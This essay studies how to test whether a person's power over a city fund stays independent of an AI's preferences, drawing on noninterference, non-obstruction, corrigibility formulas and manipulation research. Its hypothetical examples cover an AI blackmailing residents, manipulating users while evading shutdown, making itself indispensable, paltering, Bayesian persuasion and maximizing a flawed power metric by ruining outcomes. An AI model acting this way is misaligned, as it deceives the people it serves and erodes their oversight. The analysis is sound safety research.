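An AI and a resident can agree without either influencing the other, as the traffic figures showed. In Ay and Polani's simplest example, two variables copy a third. Each carries one bit of information about the other, but the information flow between them is zero. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* similarly distinguishes a theory of shared information from a theory of information flow in computer security.

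Even a complete record over time may not show whether one party influences the other. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, two parties each hold one of two values and always disagree. In the fund example, suppose the AI favours the hospital in January while the resident favours the road, and they swap every month. Each may be copying what the other favoured the month before, or each may be changing its own mind every month and ignoring the other. Both explanations produce the same record, but the flow from one party to the other is one bit if they copy each other and zero if they don't. Transfer entropy, a standard measure of information transfer that uses only the record, is zero in both cases. Setting the AI's preference in March would distinguish the two explanations, because only a resident who copies the AI would respond in April.

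Records also can't show what the resident would do if the AI preferred the road when it has always preferred the hospital. A resident who would obey the AI about the road can therefore look independent for as long as the AI doesn't want one. Carey and Everitt's distinction between two kinds of obedience illustrates the same problem. An AI is fully obedient if it would shut down whenever an intervention made the human request it. It is obedient in a weaker sense if it never ignores a request the human actually makes, so an AI that is never asked to shut down is automatically obedient in this sense.

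### Choices that change the verdict

Two people could agree on the form of the test and the bound but still disagree about whether a resident passes, because the formulas leave several things unspecified, including the range of later preferences that W can take. An AI that mildly prefers the road might add a paragraph to its briefing, which the resident ignores. If it wanted the road above everything else, it might blackmail the resident, who gives in. The resident passes if only mild preferences count, but fails if overriding ones count too.

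A reasonable version of the test counts the preferences that an AI could come to have through retraining, new evidence or drift, meaning gradual change while the AI is in use. Counting every conceivable preference would make the test almost impossible to pass near a capable AI, because some conceivable preference would lead it to do whatever was necessary to take that power away. Counting only the preference the AI will in fact have would leave nothing to compare. Nobody knows exactly which preferences a present-day AI could come to have, so a test result means little without a list of the preferences it covers.

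Carey and Everitt found that the range matters in the same way when the human's values vary instead of the AI's. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of the user's shutdown instructions. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user really values. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would leave them worse off than if it had shut down. The chatbot therefore looks safe when the test covers only the user's original values, but fails when the test includes that change.

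Another open question is whether the test should hold the AI's abilities fixed. Suppose the developer replaces the AI with a newer model that prefers the road and is also far more persuasive. The resident would have ignored the old model even if it had wanted the road, but the new one persuades them. The resident passes if the test holds abilities fixed, but fails if it compares the two models as they are.

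However, the test should not hold every ability fixed, because an AI may learn how to sway the resident because it wants the road. The test should include changes that the new preference causes and exclude changes that merely arrive with it. A city worried about the next model could instead intervene on which model it uses, but that would test the upgrade and not the preference alone.

The use of power could be a single act or a rule of conduct. Suppose a resident's rule is to build the road when traffic is heavy and leave the choice to the AI when traffic is light. This year traffic is heavy, so the resident signs for the road regardless of what the AI wants. The act passes the test, but the rule fails because the AI would decide in a year of light traffic. The strict form of the test detects this failure only if its background states include years of light traffic.

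If we test only whether the resident's decision rule changes with what the AI wants, a completely obedient resident can pass. Carey and Everitt define a decision rule as a function from what an agent observes to what it does. If the resident's rule is to sign whatever the AI's briefing recommends, that rule stays the same whatever the AI wants. To avoid this, the rule must connect the signature to circumstances that the AI doesn't influence, such as the traffic.

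Finally, a statement of the test must specify whether it applies to a person's act or to the act's outcome. Suppose a resident would sign for the road whatever the AI wants, but the AI handles the payments and would send the money to the hospital's builders if it came to prefer the hospital. The signature passes the test, but what the city gets still depends on what the AI wants. Carey and Everitt distinguish an AI's decision to obey from the shutdown itself for a similar reason, since an AI may agree to stop after creating other agents that carry on.

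The signature can also fail the test while the outcome passes. This happens if the AI can talk the resident into signing for the road but the law releases the money only for hospitals. Power is an ability to bring about outcomes, so it is usually better to test the outcome. But passing here shows only that the AI doesn't decide the outcome, and the own-values test is needed to show whether the resident does.

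### Noninterference in computer security

Computer security already has a precise requirement of this kind. Some military computers serve users with different security clearances and must keep secret information from users who lack the clearance for it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a condition called noninterference, under which nothing one group of users does affects what another group sees.

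Under their definition, the first group does not interfere with the second if deleting all of the first group's commands from any possible sequence of commands leaves the output to each member of the second group unchanged. For example, suppose one group can create, change and delete a file, and a user outside the group asks whether the file exists. If it didn't exist at the start, noninterference requires the system to answer that it doesn't exist, whatever the group has done since.

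For the fund, the AI takes the place of the first group, and the recipient's use of the fund takes the place of the output. The idea extends to people fairly easily, since Goguen and Meseguer say their approach also covers systems without computers. They also allow conditional versions, in which a user's commands must have no effect while the user lacks permission to give them. A handover could work the same way, with the AI able to affect the fund only until the resident takes over.

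Deleting an AI's actions is different from changing what it wants, so the match with the independence test is not exact. Suppose the AI sends the resident the same briefing whatever it wants, and the briefing changes the resident's mind. Deleting the briefing would change how the resident uses the power, so the AI interferes, even though the resident passes the independence test. Tschantz and colleagues use a version of noninterference that comes closer. It compares any two runs that differ only in the protected inputs, which for the fund would be the AI's preferences. For systems that involve chance, it requires the probabilities of the outputs to match. They proved that this condition fails exactly when the protected inputs have a causal effect on the outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. The condition is therefore a counterpart of the average form.

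It is not enough that both projects remain possible whatever the AI wants. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, show why with a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret digit that is itself 0 or 1. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies a condition that covers only possible outputs. But a version that always outputs the secret makes only choices that the original program allowed, and it reveals the secret. Similarly, a resident who is free to build either project may still always build the one the AI wants.

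Clarkson and Schneider also explain why noninterference is hard to check. Many requirements apply to one run of a system at a time. For example, a single run can prove that a system broke a rule against sending data over a network after reading a file. Checking noninterference requires comparing runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, makes the same point about information-flow requirements in general.

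The independence test also has this structure, so no single history can confirm that a resident is independent. Two runs with the same background state but different preferences and different uses could refute the strict form. Confirming it would require a matching pair of runs for every background state and every pair of preferences.

Programmers can make such comparisons by running two copies of a program with the same public inputs but different secrets, and checking that the public outputs always agree. Someone with a good enough simulation of the AI and the resident could do the same with two different values of W, but a real resident can't make the same decision twice in the same background state.

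The difficulty remains even when an investigator can interact with the real system. Tschantz and colleagues consider an investigator who can choose some of a system's inputs and watch its outputs, but can't look inside it or reset it. They prove that this investigator can't detect interference without risking a false alarm, because a system that ignores those inputs could have produced the same outputs. With trivial exceptions, the investigator can't establish noninterference for certain either. They instead propose randomly assigning different inputs to many cases and comparing the outputs statistically. This evidence bears on the average and graded forms, which concern probabilities, but it can't confirm that the strict form holds in every background state.

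## Whether the person's own values decide the outcome

Suppose the law forces a resident to spend the fund on a hospital. The resident passes every form of the independence test, because they sign for the hospital whatever the AI wants. But they have no control over how the fund is spent, since they would have to sign for the hospital even if they wanted the road. They therefore fail the own-values test, which checks whether their use of the fund would change with their values.

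The background state ε has so far included the recipient's values. The own-values test treats them as a separate variable, V, so that an intervention can change V and leave the traffic figures and the AI's preference alone. Three residents with different rules get different results:

| The resident's rule | Does the use change with the AI's preference? | Does the use change with the resident's values? |
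|---|---|---|
| Always build the hospital | No | No |
| Follow their own values | No | Yes |
| Follow the AI | Yes | No |

Only the resident who follows their own values passes both tests. The own-values test alone is enough to identify them here, but other cases also need the independence test. Suppose the city could also build a park, and the AI secretly removes its least favourite project from the list before the resident sees it. The resident chooses freely between the other two, so their values affect the outcome whatever the AI wants. But a resident who wants the road can get it only if the AI dislikes another project more. They therefore pass the own-values test but fail the independence test.

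Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that people get what they want. If a clerk has mislabelled the forms, residents who want the hospital get the road, and vice versa. The outcome depends on the residents' values and not on the AI's, but we wouldn't call this power. Pettit's stricter condition about content requires that people get the option they prefer.

A fuller measure would therefore show how well a person would do by their own standards, for each set of values they might have. Alex Turner, Max Harms, and Heitzig and Potham have each proposed one. Nobody can set a real person's values from outside, so all three proposals rely on a model of how someone with different values would behave.

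### Turner's non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a condition called non-obstruction. An AI meets it if switching the AI on leaves people no worse at achieving any goal in some chosen set S:

A(g, on) ≥ A(g, off) for every goal g in S

A(g, on) is the payoff a person pursuing goal g could expect with the AI switched on, and A(g, off) is the payoff they could expect with it off. Attainable utility preservation uses the same quantity, but calculates it for the AI instead of the person. Both methods cover many goals because nobody knows which one is right.

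Suppose a resident campaigning without the AI has a 50 percent chance of getting either the hospital or the road. An AI that helps with the paperwork might raise the chance to 90 percent for the hospital and 60 percent for the road. It helps one campaign more than the other but obstructs neither. An AI that builds the hospital by itself raises the hospital's chance to 100 percent and cuts the road's to zero, so it obstructs anyone who wants the road.

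An AI can meet the condition without knowing what the person wants. The person's behaviour already depends on their goal, so the AI only has to let that behaviour determine enough of the outcome. Turner's simplest example is a game in which the AI can't do this. The person can choose donuts or dogs if the AI is off, but if it is on, the AI alone chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. Whatever it chooses, it obstructs some possible goal, and the person's preferences no longer affect the result.

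Turner explains manipulation in a similar way. If he asks an AI to help him choose shoes, and he would have ended up with blue ones whatever preferences he had started with, he is probably being manipulated. He is right to say "probably", because a shopper whose employer insists on blue shoes also buys blue ones regardless of taste. The independence test can separate the two cases by considering what the shopper would have bought if the AI had favoured red. If he would still have bought blue, the employer's rule explains the purchase, and if he would have bought red, the AI's preference explains it.

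Non-obstruction can't replace the independence test, because it takes the AI's behaviour as given. An AI that is content with either project may leave the resident alone for that reason. It is then non-obstructive today, even if it would take over the fund as soon as it preferred the road.

### What to compare the AI with

Comparing with a world in which the AI is off also causes a problem. If the resident had no say over the fund before the AI arrived, A(g, off) is zero for both projects, so even an AI that builds whatever it likes counts as non-obstructive.

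One critic raised the opposite problem, that people might do extremely well at some goal without the AI. They would probably build other powerful systems and might use one to pursue a badly chosen goal. The critic's example is a world perfected for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. A non-obstructive AI would have to leave those enthusiasts at least as well off as in that world, even if a tiny sacrifice by them would enormously benefit everyone else.

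The condition can even forbid useful advice. Suppose the resident can't yet tell whether they care more about emergency care or long-term care. The hospital they are planning is ideal for emergencies but only 40 percent as good as it could be for long-term care. The AI knows of a design that is 99 percent as good for emergencies and far better for long-term care, and the resident would adopt it if they heard about it. Mentioning the design would lower what the resident can attain for emergency care from 100 percent of the ideal to 99 percent, so the strict condition forbids the AI from mentioning it.

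Turner answered that non-obstruction is a way of understanding why people want to be able to correct an AI, not a rule for an AI to follow. He also said that the comparison need not be with the AI switched off, and could be with an ordinary state of affairs, such as the early 21st century. He suggested a small margin, so that people would keep, for example, at least 98 percent of what they could otherwise attain for each goal. The critic agreed that this would deal with the likely cases, and it does allow the AI to mention the better hospital. Neither had a rule for how large the margin should be.

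A margin should be measured from the same early date for every system, so that the total loss is visible. If a city adopts one AI system after another, and each leaves residents with 98 percent of what they could attain just before, then after thirty-five systems they will have less than half of what they could attain at the start. Turner had a similar worry about systems that maximize ad clicks, each of which makes it a little harder for people to direct their lives.

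The critic doubted that anyone could cleanly define a world without powerful optimizing systems, and thought it simpler to name a moderate standard directly. That approach seems right for the fund. A resident with the right to spend it should be able to get either project, whatever their chances would have been without the AI.

### Harms's formula for power

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the central design goal for advanced AI should be corrigibility, a disposition to stay under the control of its human operators. He calls the person in charge the principal. In *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility* (2024), Harms describes people as having power over part of the world to the extent that their values shape it, through their actions, in ways that satisfy those values. The next part of the same series turns this into a formula:

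power(x) = average of v(d) − average of v(d′)

The terms are as follows:

- x is the situation, including the AI.
- v and v′ are two sets of values, each a random draw from a fixed distribution Q. A set of values gives every outcome a score.
- a is what a person with values v would do, and a′ is what a person with values v′ would do.
- d is the outcome if the person's values are v′ but they do a.
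- d′ is the outcome if the person's values are v′ and they do a′.

The formula scores both outcomes by v, so it measures how much better things go by that standard when the person acts according to v instead of v′. The person's actual values are v′ in both cases.

Harms has someone with one set of values act on a different set, to separate what people do from what others can read in their faces. In his example, a queen gives pizza a score of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50, and orders her favourite 90 percent of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered only 70 percent of the time, her power for these values is about 31. Perfectly reliable servants raise it to about 57. But if they ignore her orders and work out her favourite food from her body language, she eats pizza every day and her power is zero.

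This is stricter than the own-values test. An AI that read the resident's mind and built whatever they wanted, ignoring their signature, would make the outcome depend on the resident's values, so the resident would pass the own-values test. Harms would say the resident has no power because nothing they do makes a difference. Sen's unconscious patient is a harder case. The patient does nothing during the treatment, but their earlier objection was an act, and the doctors would have behaved differently without it.

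Q has to be fixed in advance because, if it were the AI's estimate of what people really value, the AI could often raise their measured power by making their values more random. Fixing Q removes that incentive but gives the AI no reason to leave people's values alone. Harms therefore combined the gain in power with a measure of how little the person's values had changed, comparing both with what would happen if the AI were inactive.

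### How an AI could score well by ruining everything

In 2025 Harms announced that the formula had a disastrous flaw. An AI that maximized it could score well by ruining the world whenever a person's acts matched their values.

The fund shows how this works. Suppose there are two equally likely sets of values. One gives the hospital 1 and the road 0, and the other gives the road 1 and the hospital 0. Both give a ruined city −10. The AI can read the resident's values and bring about any outcome. An obedient AI builds what the resident signs for. A destructive AI does so only if the signature conflicts with the resident's values, and ruins the city if the two match. Each cell below shows v(d) minus v(d′):

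| Values that score the outcome (v) | Resident's values (v′) | Obedient AI | Destructive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Hospital | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Hospital | Road | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Road | Hospital | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−10) = 11 |
| Road | Road | 1 − 1 = 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 5.5 |

When v and v′ are the same, the ruined city appears in both terms and cancels out. When they differ, it appears only in the second term, which is subtracted, so the damage raises the score. The destructive AI scores eleven times as much as the obedient one, and worse damage would raise its score further.

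Real people usually sign for what they want, so in practice this AI would ruin the city almost every time. The resident would fail the own-values test because the city ends up in ruins whichever project they value. The AI obeys only when someone acts against their own values, which happens often in the formula's imagined cases but rarely anywhere else. Armstrong's subagent escaped its penalty in a similar way, by holding the builder back only if the builder pursued a particular goal, which the builder never did.

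Harms found the flaw while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. None of the other researchers who had read the work had noticed it, although he adds that few had checked the mathematics. The simpler of the two repairs he discussed drops the second average and keeps only v(d). The other keeps the second average but adds a third random set of values, v*. In that average, the person then does what v′ recommends while their actual values are v*, so their acts and values match by chance equally often in both averages.

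The original formula had another weakness, which Harms had noticed in 2024 without being sure how much it mattered. An AI can also raise the score by making each outcome as bad as possible for people with other values. A spiteful AI of this kind would build the hospital for a resident who signed for it, but would do so in a way that someone who wanted the road would score at −10. With the same figures as before, the scores are:

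| Formula | Obedient AI | Destructive AI | Spiteful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Without the second average | 1 | −4.5 | 1 |
| With a third set of values | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 |

Both repairs rank the obedient AI above the destructive one. But the version with a third set of values still favours the spiteful AI by a wide margin, because it keeps the minus sign. Harms objected to it partly for that reason, and also because it is more complicated and doesn't cleanly capture what power means.

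Dropping the second average removes the reward for spite, but the formula then no longer measures power. A resident legally bound to the hospital would score 0.5, since half of the possible values favour hospitals. Harms worried instead that if a person's act left their values unclear, the AI would tend to serve whatever values were most common in Q. If most of those values would be better served by an AI with more power, the AI might gather power until the person made their values clear.

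Harms discarded the formula, keeping it only as a cautionary example. He still thinks corrigibility is a good target, and he had warned from the start against building such formulas into an AI's training. The formula gives sensible answers about the queen's ordinary servants, who aren't trying to maximize it. It becomes dangerous when a capable AI has a reason to look for situations where the score doesn't match the person's real control.

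### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham also design their measure for an AI to maximize, although they recommend doing so only softly, in case the measure misses something important. They first calculate the person's capability C(g) for each possible goal g. It is 1 if the person has already attained the goal. Otherwise, it is the capability they can expect to have one step later, multiplied by a discount slightly below 1. C(g) is therefore the probability that the person will attain the goal, with later success counting for less. The person's power is

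I = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

where ζ is a number above 1 that determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2.

If a person can choose with certainty between k goals, and we ignore delay, their capability for each goal is 1. Raising 1 to any exponent gives 1, so the sum is k and the person's power is log₂ k bits. A choice between two projects gives one bit, a choice among four gives two, and a choice among eight gives three. The bits from independent choices add up, so a resident who can choose between two projects and, separately, among four designs for a new library has three bits.

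If the k outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, each capability is 1/k. With ζ at 2, the sum is k × (1/k)² = 1/k, and the person's power is −log₂ k bits. If a coin toss decides what happens to the fund, the resident has −1 bit of power. One reason to set ζ to 2 is that full choice and pure chance are then equally far from zero, which is the person's power when the outcome never varies.

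Because the measure favors reliability, zero bits doesn't always mean that a person's values make no difference. A resident who gets whichever project they want about 71 percent of the time has capabilities of 0.71 and 0.71. Their squares add up to about 1, so the resident has roughly zero bits, the same as someone who can only get the hospital. Yet only the first resident's values change what the city is likely to get, so the measure can rank situations but can't replace the own-values test.

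The measure also allows for human error. Turner's critic pointed out that if a calculation assumes people pursue their goals skilfully, an AI could satisfy it while leaving them in serious trouble whenever they make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham instead assume that people sometimes choose badly, and more often when they have more options. Suppose a person is about twenty times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, that person's score is highest, at 2.4 bits, with about 19 options. With 100 options, the score falls to 1.5 bits because the person would usually pick something they didn't want.

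An AI can't raise this score with the trick that worked against Harms's formula. The measure changes the person's goal and lets their behaviour follow from it, so it doesn't rely on cases where someone acts against their own values. It also subtracts nothing for outcomes that other goals would favour. An AI that ruined the city whenever people acted on their values would make them less able to achieve any ordinary goal, so their measured power would fall.

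The result does depend on how the designers divide up the goals. If they count a two-lane road and a four-lane road as separate goals, a resident who can get the hospital or either road has 1.6 bits instead of one, although the resident may not care how many lanes the road has. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and offer a version that treats every possible state of the world as a goal.

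Heitzig and Potham also expect that an AI maximizing the measure might sometimes deceive people. Suppose two residents must both sign to get what they want, but each refuses because they expect the other to refuse. An AI could help them by falsely telling each that the other had agreed. The measure alone would count success achieved through deception the same as any other success. They suggest adding a penalty for letting people's beliefs about one another drift away from the AI's own model of how those people behave.

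A more important omission is how people respond to the AI's policy, which is its full plan for what to do in every situation. The model predicts what a person with a given goal would do in a given situation. That situation reflects the AI's past conduct, so the model can include a resident who has learned to trust the AI's briefings or to fear the AI. But the prediction doesn't depend on the AI's policy, because people can see what an AI has done but can't see its policy.

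That is reasonable for most purposes, but it leaves out people who correctly guess what an AI would do before it has done anything of the kind. Suppose the AI could not stop the road but would punish the resident for building it, and that it has never punished or threatened anyone. In the model, a resident who wants the road signs for it and gets it, so they have one bit of power. A real resident who foresaw the punishment might sign for the hospital instead, and would then have zero bits. This also matters for the independence test, because if the AI came to want something else, its policy would change, and the model would leave out any effect of the resident anticipating that change.

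The calculation also takes the AI's actual policy as given, apart from an optional variant in which the AI assumes that it may turn hostile. A resident with a contented AI therefore has one bit, even if they would have none once the AI came to prefer the hospital. One could correct for this by repeating the calculation under do(W = hospital) and do(W = road). If the resident has the full bit both times, they get the project they want regardless of what the AI wants, so they pass both tests. Equal scores below the maximum would not show this, because a resident who always obeys the AI has zero bits both times even though what they build depends entirely on what the AI wants.

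## When responding to the AI's wishes is harmless

Sensible people consider what others want. A resident who builds the road partly because the AI wants it may have made a good deal, been considerate or taken sound advice. But if they would have built the hospital had the AI wanted that, they fail the strict independence test. That test seems too strict, because a person whom nobody could influence would be a poor choice to run a city's fund.

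### Bargaining, courtesy and advice

Suppose the hospital is worth 10 to the resident and the road is worth 8. The AI can offer a service worth 5 in return for the project it prefers, or threaten to do 5 worth of damage if it doesn't get that project. Each cell shows what the resident builds and how well they do:

| What the AI does | If it prefers the hospital | If it prefers the road |
|---|---|---|
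| Nothing | Hospital, 10 | Hospital, 10 |
| Makes the offer | Hospital, 15 | Road, 13 |
| Makes the threat | Hospital, 10 | Road, 8 |

The offer and the threat have the same effect on what the resident builds, so the independence test can't distinguish them. But the offer leaves the resident better off than if the AI had done nothing, and they can turn it down without losing anything, while the threat leaves them worse off or no better.

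Bargaining is harmless only while the AI has modest wealth. An offer of 5 works here because the resident only slightly prefers the hospital. If the road were worth 1 to them, they would refuse. But an AI that could always offer 100 would decide every project, giving it power over the fund through its wealth rather than a signature.

Responding out of courtesy is different from responding to an offer. In *Giving Practical Reasons*, the philosopher David Enoch gives the example of a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest you. You have no reason to read it until the writer asks you to, and the request gives you one. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving. As a review on the legal site Jotwell explains, he contrasts it with pointing out a reason that someone already had, as an adviser does, and with changing the facts so that an existing reason applies, as the AI's offer does.

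Daniel Weltman argues in *What Makes Requests Normative?* that requests don't create reasons but only reveal information that matters to the decision. If that is right, deferring to the AI out of courtesy makes sense only if the AI's wanting the road matters in itself, which is less obvious for an AI than for a colleague.

The graded form of the test can allow for courtesy without settling this dispute. Suppose the resident defers to the AI only when they think two projects are equally good, which happens in one decision out of twenty. The AI's preference then changes the probability that either project is chosen by at most 0.05, so the resident would pass in a city that set the bound at 0.1. A resident who deferred to the AI on everything would fail, even if they did so out of politeness.

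Advice is the most important case. Suppose the AI wants the resident to build the road rather than the hospital, so it tells the resident that an old bridge may have to close next year. This is true, and it would have persuaded the resident no matter who said it. If the AI had wanted the hospital, it would have kept quiet about the bridge, and the resident would have built the hospital.

The resident did nothing wrong by listening, but the AI still chose the project, because it chose whether to mention the bridge. The resident fails the test because the AI would have stayed silent about the bridge if it had wanted something different. If the AI would have reported the bridge whatever it wanted, the resident could follow its advice and still pass. So the strict test lets people follow an AI's advice only if that advice would stay the same when the AI's wishes change.

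### Influence through judgment and around it

A natural way to relax the test is to forbid only influence that bypasses the resident's judgment, such as deception, threats and manipulation. The resident's use of the fund could then depend on the AI's later preferences, as long as the AI influenced the resident through reasons they could weigh for themselves. In a causal model, this means allowing some paths from the AI's preferences to the resident's use of the fund and blocking others, as path-specific objectives do.

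The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed a similar condition for personal autonomy, called procedural independence. On his account, autonomous people endorse their own values on reflection, and no outside influence has made that reflection alien to them. In *Personal Autonomy*, Vice (1999) argues that people can meet both conditions and still not be autonomous.

Bypassing someone's judgment is hard to define. According to Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories of manipulation into accounts based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Taken literally, bypassing reason covers only things like hypnosis and subliminal messages as popularly imagined. Trickery covers an AI that gives the resident a false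 belief or an unwarranted fear, and pressure covers one that nags until the resident gives in, but neither covers both.

Philosophers have tried to unify these accounts. Robert Noggle argues that manipulation always works by inducing a mistake, and that pressure does this by getting people to act against their better judgment. Shlomo Cohen thinks that no definition will work, because manipulation shades into ordinary influence. AI researchers face the same problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says that rational persuasion requires transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to apply the distinction.

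Alan Strudler's partial definition of manipulation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests a practical check. He says it is manipulation to change someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because they are unaware of it. So we could ask whether the AI's influence would still work if the resident knew exactly what it was doing and why. A false traffic forecast wouldn't, but an open offer, a polite request or the news about the bridge probably would. Threats would also pass this check, since they work only if the victim knows about them, so the city would have to forbid them separately.

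Experiments suggest that this kind of knowledge makes a large difference. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with chatbots instructed to change their minds. Without a warning, attitudes moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. A short warning that AI systems can have motives and may present information selectively reduced the change by about 48 percent. Also telling participants which side their chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

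These results don't show how much of the chatbots' influence bypassed people's judgment. Some participants may have discounted good arguments after reading the warning, and some of the remaining influence may have come from falsehoods they didn't notice. For the fund, the results mean a city shouldn't expect a notice saying "this AI favours the road" to make the AI's briefings harmless.

### True information, selectively chosen

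A ban on influence that bypasses judgment is hardest to apply when everything the AI says is true. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who wants a patient to turn down an expensive treatment. The doctor truthfully says that 10 percent of patients don't survive it, instead of that 90 percent do, and the patient decides it is too risky.

Gorin goes further and argues that even good reasons and sound arguments can be manipulative. A manipulator cares only whether a reason works, and sometimes a good reason works best. In one example, someone spends two months giving a friend sensible advice, only so that the friend will later believe an outrageous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. Gorin thinks the friend was manipulated all along, even though all the advice was good and the friend was right to follow it.

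An AI could build up trust in the same way, by writing excellent briefings for years. If it would have written the same briefings whatever it wanted, the resident's decisions in those years would pass the independence test. But the resident's rule of trusting the briefings would fail the test, because the AI could exploit that rule once it cared about a project.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how far mostly true statements can mislead. They had people talk to the language model GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory the participants were unsure of. Belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory and left it free to lie, and still rose by 4.55 points when they also told it to use only accurate claims.

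In that second experiment, an automated fact-check rated only about 6 percent of the model's claims as clearly false, but about nine in ten of the theories as false. Costello and colleagues call this use of truthful statements to mislead "paltering", and point out that fact-checkers can't flag individual claims that are accurate. Requiring accuracy did help. In about 15 percent of the conversations the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it had about 64 percent of its earlier effect.

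Paltering may be rare when lying is an option. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which human and AI persuaders made misleading statements but no false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. But human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category they looked for. A city that punished its AI only for false statements would therefore push it towards the behaviour that is hardest to detect.

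The AI has to leave some facts out of its briefing, but its wish for the road doesn't have to determine which ones. Its selection therefore can't be defended just on the grounds that no briefing can include everything. People make a similar argument about cafeterias, where some food has to be at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded train, who can't help bumping into people but may not use this as an excuse to push a rival out of the door.

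Selection can work even on a perfectly rational resident who knows what the AI is doing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that traffic will be heavy next year, and the resident will build the road only if heavy traffic is at least as likely as light traffic. Without more information, they build the hospital. The AI wants the road, so it commissions a survey and publishes both the design and the result. The survey always predicts heavy traffic when traffic will be heavy, but also predicts it a quarter of the time when traffic will be light.

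The chance that the survey predicts heavy traffic is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. Half of those predictions are correct, which is just enough for the resident to build the road. An AI that wanted the hospital wouldn't commission a survey. The AI's preference therefore raises the chance of the road from 0 to 40 percent, even though nobody lied, hid anything or interfered with the resident's reasoning. Economists call this technique Bayesian persuasion.

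The survey neither harms nor helps the resident. Without it, they build the right project whenever traffic is light, which is 80 percent of the time. With it, they are right whenever traffic is heavy (20 percent of all cases) and in three quarters of the cases when it is light (60 percent of all cases), which also adds up to 80 percent. A fully accurate survey would have made them right every time. The AI has designed the survey so that all the benefit goes to itself. A ban on bypassing judgment would allow this, but the strict independence test detects it.

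### Good decisions instead of independent ones

Carey and Everitt offer an alternative that places no direct limit on influence. Instead, it requires that the human can stop the AI and does so whenever stopping it would be better. They call this property shutdown instructability. Let U be how good the outcome is for the human, where zero is an acceptable level, and let U_off be how good it would be if the AI shut down. Shutting down includes any other systems the AI has created. There are three conditions:

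- **Obedience:** the AI is fully obedient in the sense defined earlier, so a request to shut down would always work.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests a shutdown whenever the information they have makes the expected value of U lower than that of U_off. They may also request one at other times.
- **Caution:** the expected value of U_off is at least zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that if all three conditions hold, the expected value of U is at least zero, so the human can expect to end up no worse than the acceptable level. The proof considers each thing the human might know when deciding whether to stop the AI:

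1. If letting the AI continue would be worse than a shutdown, a vigilant human requests a shutdown. The AI obeys, so the human gets U_off.
2. Otherwise, the human can expect to do at least as well as they would with a shutdown.
3. So whatever the human knows, the expected value of U is at least that of U_off. Averaging over everything they might know gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off].
4. By caution, E[U_off] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

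The fund shows why each condition is necessary. Suppose the AI's help is worth 4 to the resident in 70 percent of cases and −10 in the other 30 percent, and the resident can tell which case they are in. Dismissing the AI would leave them with 1 in the good cases and −1 in the bad ones. If the resident never dismisses the AI, or if it ignores the dismissal, they can expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2. If they dismiss it in the bad cases and it obeys, they can expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5.

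Caution prevents the AI from making itself indispensable. If the AI set things up so that dismissing it in a bad case would leave the resident with −12, even a vigilant resident would keep it and accept −10. The resident's expected result would again be −0.2, even though the AI would have obeyed any request to stop.

Obedience and vigilance also protect people whose values change. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meets both conditions exactly when it is non-obstructive, in Turner's sense, for every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. If the AI would disobey in any situation, one could construct values by which that disobedience would be arbitrarily bad.

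The conditions rule out the threats, deception and withholding of information that an AI might use to avoid a shutdown, but not all manipulation. Carey and Everitt's example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 to the person and the manipulation takes away 5, the person gets 95 by letting the AI continue and perhaps 0 by shutting it down. A vigilant person would let it continue even if they knew about the manipulation. They would rather have the cure without the manipulation, but the definition compares what the AI does only with a shutdown.

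The person in this example fails the independence test, since they wouldn't have given the AI more computing power if it had wanted something else. An AI that had done less good could not have manipulated them this way and still met Carey and Everitt's conditions, so the more useful an AI is, the more it can manipulate people under those conditions.

### Who decides and how well it turns out

The independence test protects the resident's role as the one who decides, while shutdown instructability protects them from bad results. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its definition of control, which is the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A resident who builds the hospital on a flood plain despite the AI's accurate warning may pass the independence test and still lose the hospital in the first flood. If the AI picks every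 project instead, the resident may do well for years without setting any goals.

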